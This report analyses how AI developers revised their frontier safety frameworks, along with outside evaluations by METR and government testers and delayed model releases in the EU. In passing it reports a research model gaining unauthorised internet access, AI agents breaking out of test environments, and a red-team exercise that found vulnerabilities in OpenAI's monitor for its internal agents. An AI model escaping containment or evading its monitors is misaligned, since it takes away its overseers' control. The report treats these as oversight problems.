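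For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what must follow from a test result. Rewording alone does not count, and a change that strengthens a commitment in one respect but weakens it in another counts as a weakening.

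Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account. A change is announced if the account tells the reader that this commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, then

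strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

lenient silent revision rate = S / (A + P + S)

Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, contained 21 material changes, of which the changelog announced 3, partially announced 5 and left out 13. The rate of unannounced changes is 86% (18/21) under the strict count, which includes partially announced changes, and 62% (13/21) under the lenient count, which excludes them. One partially announced change reduced how often Microsoft promised to discuss improving the framework, from every six months to at least every twelve. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which does not show that the promised frequency was halved.

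### What the companies changed

Companies published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published none. Across the eight, companies failed to announce 252 of 392 material changes (64%) on the strict count and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The difference is 134 changes for which they named the general subject but not the change itself. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 it deleted the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new wording gives outsiders no figure for judging whether progress has reached the threshold.

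Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The 75% figure excludes the existing commitments that did not change materially, about 43% of the total, and 173 new commitments. If the new commitments are included, these 230 changes make up 48% of all material changes.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict count, they failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and the rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions with an account of the changes. On the lenient count, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies thus mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as the subject of a strengthening, but less often made clear how it had changed. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the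 people who write changelogs may just be most eager to describe what they have added.

Some unannounced changes affected outsiders' ability to check a company's claims. In 2023 OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The 2025 version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and this change was not among the twelve items in its changelog.

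Publishing a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, helped disclose changes, while the length of a company's explanation made little difference. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed two. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, version 3.0 of February 2026. Its announcement explained at length why it was loosening some commitments, but 58 of the 86 material changes went unannounced on the strict count.

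The main weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model did the first pass, and Claude models also did the repeat codings that tested its reliability. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, so a bias in its favour could have passed through every check. The models agreed closely on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes, but much less on whether a company had announced them. On that question, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum even for tentative conclusions is 0.667.

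Most of that disagreement was over whether changes were announced or only partially announced. The line between partial announcement and silence had also moved during the study. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, though counting by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers it to 49%. Nobody has measured the same thing for safety policies in other industries, so it is not known whether any of these rates is unusually high.

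### Before and after the legal duties

The table sorts the twelve revisions by the duties in force when each appeared. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Duties in force | Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | New | Unannounced, strict | Unannounced, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
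| None | xAI, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
| None | OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| EU | xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
| EU | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| EU | xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| EU and California | Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| EU and California | Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
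| EU and California | Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| EU and California | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| EU and California | xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |
| EU and California | Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Zhu divides the revisions at 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect. The strict rate was 60% before that date and 67% after it. With a dividing line of August 2025, when the EU's duties began, the figures are 56% and 68%. Neither split shows companies becoming more open about their revisions. The share of changes that weakened an existing commitment fell from 78% to 72% using the California date and from 87% to 70% using the EU date.

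These differences are too small and rest on too few revisions to show an effect in either direction. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have accounts from both before and after the Californian date. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The sample also leaves out Anthropic's redlined revisions, four of which came after January 2026. If each contained five material changes, like the one that Zhu traced, including them would lower the later rate from 67% to 62%. The law also may not bind every company in the lower half of the table. Very few models exceed California's computing threshold, and Naver, a South Korean company, may well have none that do.

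The clearest change is that the frameworks have grown. Of the 173 new commitments, 121 appeared after 1 January 2026, although Meta alone added 57 of them.

xAI's revisions come closest to showing an effect of the law. The company published a new version on 30 December 2025, two days before California's duty began, with the statute's phrase "frontier artificial intelligence" in its title. Eight of its nine material changes added or strengthened a commitment. Six months later xAI revised the document again, and 24 of the 44 changes weakened it. One removed a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers in a standard test. xAI replaced the limit with a statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which borrows the EU Act's term for its upper tier but is harder to check.

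Zhu found no account of the June revision. xAI should have published a justification within 30 days if California's duty applies to it and if these changes amount to a "material modification", a term the statute does not define.

### A framework written for the law

Anthropic appears to have created its Frontier Compliance Framework because of regulation. The company published it on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic uses the framework to meet SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and calls its older Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

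Anthropic's compliance framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic sorts model capabilities into tiers for each risk and explains how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. In March 2026 it added tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's rules cover but California's do not. It also promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found that the wording of this promise follows the Californian statute almost verbatim.

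The law seems to have preserved some promises that Anthropic no longer makes voluntarily. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the February 2026 revision removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations. The compliance framework still covers all of these, which fall within California's definition of catastrophic risk.

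The same revision ended Anthropic's best-known promise, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Two months earlier, when Anthropic presented its compliance framework, it had welcomed California's SB 53 partly because the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic published a long explanation for dropping the pause commitment. The law apparently did not prevent the change, because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

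Moving a promise into the compliance framework can give it legal force while making it vaguer. Until 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy said the company would develop plans for security audits. It expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, tests of a sample of its controls, and periodic attacks by well-known outside experts. After the revision, the nearest equivalent was a statement in the compliance framework that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". California can sue if Anthropic fails to do this, but almost any programme of testing and review would meet the requirement.

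Outsiders also cannot check how the compliance framework has changed. By the time Zhu assembled the corpus, Anthropic had replaced the framework three times and removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts it. According to the June 2026 entry in the changelog, which is still available, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Without the old text, a reader cannot tell whether the revision raised or lowered the threshold. A researcher or journalist who suspected that Anthropic had broken its framework in April would also need the version that applied then.

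Anthropic keeps better public records of promises that no law requires. Its website has past versions of the voluntary policy, with redlines for most of the recent ones. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of former safety goals, including one on automated red-teaming that the company completed in October 2026, about three months early.

The changelog also shows that Anthropic adjusts the compliance framework to match its voluntary policy. In July 2026 it changed a threshold for automated AI research in the framework "to align with updates" to the policy, which it had revised sixteen days earlier. Anthropic therefore still sets the legally binding thresholds.

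### How firm the promises are

Comparing versions shows whether promises have become stronger or weaker, but not how strong they were to begin with. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A statement that the company "will" do something scored higher than one that it "may consider" doing it.

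Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding, and a young industry could hardly be expected to match nuclear power. A fairer benchmark is a framework that combines the best existing provision on every criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median.

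The scores were especially uneven on measures that would help outsiders check a company's claims. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual external audits, though SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual outside review that covers only whether it followed its procedures. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

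Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written and warn that their practice may be better or worse. xAI, for instance, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scoring also involved judgement. One researcher proposed most of the initial scores, and two others reviewed them. The assessment covers Anthropic's policy before version 3.0, so it is best read as a baseline from just before California's duty began.

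A later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers the first five months under that duty. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The Index has 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. In that area, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

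The other four companies, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had published no framework. Mistral, a French company, had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one. Not doing so does not show that it broke EU law, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office. Comparisons of public documents may therefore miss some of what companies write in response to the EU's rules.

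The Index found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Some of the faults were old. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had criticised xAI for not explaining what it would do if a model crossed a threshold, and the experts made the same complaint seven months later.

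They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

The grades are less exact than they look. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, the individual grades are confidential, and a new member joined the panel in 2026. The grades also don't independently confirm SaferAI's results, because the Index used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence. Both assessments indicate that a framework can be long and detailed without committing its developer to much.

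### Adaptation, retreat and the cost of a promise

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had good reason to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would overtake it and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. The commitment also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have meant an expensive delay. In any case, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors failed to match them. Williams and Freund conclude that it was better to give up the commitment openly than to keep one that the company would probably not honour.

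Williams and Freund also note that, in return, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public risk report every three to six months, explaining its decisions to proceed and covering some models used only inside the company. A weaker promise with better reporting could leave outsiders knowing more about what Anthropic does. But Anthropic writes these reports itself and must submit them to independent review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also worry that admitting to high risk in a report would cause less alarm than breaking a promise, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding the reporting.

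Zhu's method cannot settle this dispute because it counts a sensible weakening the same as a reckless one. Knowing what prompted a revision helps more. A company that had learned something could cite the test or failed safeguard that changed its mind. A revision is harder to judge when a company changes a threshold just as one of its models approaches it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and after its Astra model had come close to the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI could be applying lessons from the break-in, or it could be changing the threshold because Astra was close to it.

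A developer that weakens its written commitments may still act cautiously. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The legal duties themselves may also lead companies to promise less, for fear of penalties. The most direct evidence is Microsoft's changelog, where the company cited regulation when it changed the interval between framework reviews from six months to twelve. The EU's Code requires a review at least once a year. xAI also dropped its numerical limit, which fits this pattern, though it gave no reason.

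The wider record gives this theory little support. If fear of penalties were the main cause, weakenings should have become more common once the duties began, but their share fell slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI also loosened dozens of commitments in 2024 and early 2025, before any of these laws applied to them. They may have been preparing for regulation, but competition and second thoughts about early promises explain those changes at least as well.

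The law also sets a minimum for what a company must promise. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework that marks which passages come from the EU's rules and which from SB 53. A company that had promised nothing would have to write a good deal to fill it in, but one that already promised more than the template contains could use it to see which commitments it could drop and still comply.

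Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Companies could still weaken a commitment, but they would have to disclose it. The EU could start without new legislation, because signatories to the Code must already send the AI Office each update within five business days, and the office could compare the versions itself.

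## Case reports on outside testing of models

A published framework shows what a developer has promised, but only someone with access to the company's models and records can check whether it keeps the promise. Several developers gave outsiders much more of this access in 2026. No US law in force at the time required it, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires it with exceptions.

### Testing by the US government

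Five developers have agreed to let the US government test their models before release. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. The agreements are voluntary, and the tests focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine traces the testing to the Biden administration, so it predates the duties that the EU and US states now impose.

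President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on cybersecurity. He directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified method for measuring how well models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no licensing or pre-approval requirement, so a developer can release the model without giving the government access.

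The White House reportedly discussed mandatory reviews before dropping the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but held back, saying it could get in the way of America's lead over China. Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference in the version he signed twelve days later, a cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

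The firm also asks whether officials will use these voluntary reviews to extract concessions from developers. Officials have other means of pressure, such as the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which came ten days after the order even though the company already had a testing agreement. A developer could reasonably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

Government testing lets someone other than the developer examine its safety claims, but the public learns much less from it. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, so outsiders may not even find out which models qualify.

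### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Private evaluators have published more. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models in October 2025, before California's law took effect, and published further reviews of the company's risk reports in March and May 2026. Between these reviews, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

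The May review is a good example of what an outsider can add. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research, citing in part an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report.

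In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

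METR published its first large study of Anthropic three weeks later. It had begun the work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, so the study cannot show what those terms alone made possible. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the single question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

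Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

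The study also helped METR check Anthropic's own account. In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed it.

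Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that the outside review influenced the disclosure, but Anthropic had the same data all along, and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose a risk that investors might consider important.

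### What a redacted report lets a reader check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic did so and whether the study's findings depended on what was missing. A table in the study lists the kinds of material METR could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

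Readers of the public version can see how METR worked, how uncertain it was and how far the published figures support its conclusion. Those figures alone make a weaker case than METR does. Mowshowitz points out that somebody looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models and on evidence that METR saw but could not publish. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for the most important part of the case, though without METR they would have had only Anthropic's.

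The study's value as an outside check depends on METR's independence. Anthropic did not pay for the study, though it gave METR free use of its models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not appear to need Anthropic's money. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

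In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that it is. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This objection seems more serious, and METR has partly conceded it by noting that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

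In one example of the problem from the study, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, so METR could report only that the check was dropped. Readers at least know that the question remains open, which they would not have learned from a report that Anthropic wrote about itself.

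Redactions matter less in the report on the pilot with four companies. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redacted material contained nothing else important to its conclusions, so readers can weigh the report's argument with more confidence even without the raw data. The reason for the November redactions applies to competitors, not to every reader. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, argues that Congress should subpoena the material from Anthropic. A legislature or regulator could then check METR's conclusion without publishing anything that competitors could use.

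### OpenAI's pauses, safety cases and assessors

OpenAI opened up to outsiders after a summer of growing concern about cyber risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that in early August the company said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and slowed the model down. On 18 August it paused some of its frontier training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the growing concern to the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face.

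A second pause followed within weeks, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what the company has changed since. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

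OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft would be hard. Under the November document, a model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release.

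These changes could be large, but OpenAI sets the standard for its own safety cases and reviews. Outsiders can verify them only if the company lets someone see the evidence. In mid-November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that the company may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

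Anthropic has given one organisation broad access, while OpenAI has divided the work among four. Using several assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgement, but assessors with narrow remits may miss problems that fall between them. A delay could also matter a great deal if a report appeared only after the model's release.

An earlier exercise shows why continuing access would be useful. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An assessor with continuing access could check the fixes by trying the attacks again.

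### Law, accidents and reputation

Timing alone cannot separate the law's influence from that of the accidents, because the AI Office's power to fine took effect between the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first pause, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the same summer.

At OpenAI, the accidents explain the changes better than the laws do. Both pauses came soon after a specific failure or warning, and the new safeguards closely match what went wrong. A model reached the internet, so OpenAI removed the connection and built a faster way to stop the model. None of the laws requires either measure.

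The law may still have made it riskier to continue as before. OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of a threshold in its own safety framework, which California can now enforce. The European Commission issued a public reminder about recalls nine days before the second pause. Nothing published so far shows that either consideration was decisive, and OpenAI wrote its threshold before California's law existed.

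OpenAI's reputation was under pressure as well. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes employee resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments. At a staff meeting in September, chief executive Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it has proposed common rules that would also apply to its competitors. Having already taken this precaution, OpenAI has an obvious interest in requiring its rivals to do the same.

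Anthropic's motives are harder to separate. Its October announcement cited Amodei's commitment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is a political pledge, but it shows that governments can influence testing without passing a law. Anthropic may also have been preparing for mandatory audits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Illinois's audits start within that period, in 2028, and would create demand for this kind of work. But Accenture also advises large businesses on using AI, and those customers might want independent evaluation whatever the law requires.

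Expecting regulation can also have the opposite effect, if a company offers voluntary oversight in the hope of avoiding compulsory oversight. Gyges suspects Anthropic of this, and argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The arrangement would look much the same from outside under either motive. Anthropic's motive would be easier to judge if the company had to take a position on a bill that required embedded evaluators and let a regulator choose them.

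There is little public evidence about investors beyond Anthropic's share filing. Case reports also come only from companies that let outsiders test their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of them. The reports therefore cannot show how common outside testing is across the industry, or whether the same laws affected developers that allowed none.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

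Legislators have argued about compulsory outside testing since before the current state laws existed. After vetoing an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, California's governor commissioned an expert report, which proposed third-party evaluations in June 2025. Legislators added a requirement for them to SB 53 the following month, according to CSIS, but the final law left it out. Fierce opposition ended a similar requirement in New York. Massachusetts is considering a bill that, like the California and New York laws, would only make developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois has made outside evaluation compulsory, and a Michigan bill would do the same, but it is not close to passing.

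There are similar disagreements in Washington. After the June executive order, Senator Josh Hawley called on Congress to pass a bill he had introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would make federal reviews of advanced AI systems mandatory. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also told Roll Call that Congress should make government reviews mandatory.

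Opponents of a mandate can point out that nobody has settled what an evaluation should involve. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company pays Accenture itself but says pooled or government money would be better. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes wider doubts about both the science of these tests and the independence of the evaluators. A law passed too early could entrench a poor method and certify companies that pass it.

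A shortage of evaluators is a weaker objection to outside testing than it seems. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it once a year at each of the five developers with federal testing agreements would take about 135 person-weeks, or roughly three people working full time. A full audit would cover many more questions, and few people have the skills to do one well. But on METR's figures, staffing studies like this one would cost little compared with what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend.

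The main argument for a mandate concerns disagreements between a company and its evaluator. METR had unusually good access but still could not finish the check on computing power after Anthropic dropped it. A statute could require a company to complete an agreed set of checks and give a regulator the unredacted results. It could also stop a developer from replacing an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Voluntary access has produced useful findings while both companies wanted to be seen to cooperate, but neither has yet faced a report that would force it to withdraw a profitable model.

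## Records of delayed, withheld and restricted releases

Outsiders usually have to rely on a developer's own account of how it tests a model, but they can see when and where the model becomes available. If a rule makes a market costly or legally uncertain, models should reach it later, in reduced form or not at all. Release records show some of these effects in Europe, though so far mainly because of a law much older than the AI Act. They also show that developers give different users different levels of access, which no AI law requires, and that a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users.

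### Late arrivals in Europe

In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026), researchers at GovAI compared access in the United States, the EU and the UK to 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. If a model reached the EU or UK late or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (roughly 41) and 7% in the UK (roughly 26). These add up to about 67, close to the 68 cases whose causes the researchers assessed, so the 68 appear to count each market separately. If so, a release delayed or withheld in both markets counts as two cases.

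These percentages count a short delay the same as a permanent absence, and a minor model the same as a flagship. The researchers therefore also looked at the best model available at each moment, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic opened the model's programming interface in Europe and the US at the same time, so the delay affected people who wanted to use the chatbot but not software firms building on the model.

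Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. Leaving Meta out would therefore lower the overall rate in both places.

Delays generally became less common over the eight years, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market. They suggest this was because the companies had grown from research groups into businesses, with proper compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators had also begun to explain how data protection law applies to language models. Europe was adding AI rules during the same years, so the number of rules evidently doesn't predict the number of delays well.

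Delays may fall even if the rules matter just as much. A company that once launched in America and dealt with European law afterwards may now design a product for both markets from the start, perhaps with less personal data or fewer features. The rules would then affect the model instead of its release date, so comparing dates would miss their effect.

### Why the companies held models back

GovAI's researchers tentatively identified regulation as the main cause, though not always the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases (82%). In nine others, the main cause appeared to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the biggest regulatory obstacle, especially where it concerned training on personal data. It affected models that handle images, audio or live video more often than text-only models.

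In 2024, Meta wanted to train a model on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused the plan after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, asked it to wait, Tech Monitor reported in an article on the cancelled European launch of Meta's AI assistant. Meta then decided not to release in the EU the multimodal version of its Llama model, which could handle images, audio and video. A spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.

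Meta still planned to release a text-only Llama in the EU and the multimodal one in the UK, even though the UK had kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in its own law. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta suggested the problem was how long EU regulators took to interpret the regulation. This fits the explanation given by the GovAI researchers, who attribute the gap between the two markets to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on training and deployment. Legislators who want fewer delays might therefore achieve more by getting regulators to answer questions quickly than by rewriting the law.

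Britain is still an imperfect comparison group because the EU has other rules that Britain does not share, including the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, lists that act among the reasons companies most often give for late launches. The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the act, or any other law besides data protection, had caused the delays in their data.

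Public sources are also less reliable on the causes than on the dates, since only the company knows why it waited. Blaming a regulator looks better than admitting that the product was unfinished, and it helps a company that is lobbying for looser rules. Meta complained about unpredictability but did not name a provision that it feared breaking. Regulation could also be undercounted as a cause if companies with legal worries kept quiet to avoid provoking an investigation. Even if the researchers were wrong about a third of the 56 cases, regulation would still be the main cause of more than half of the 68.

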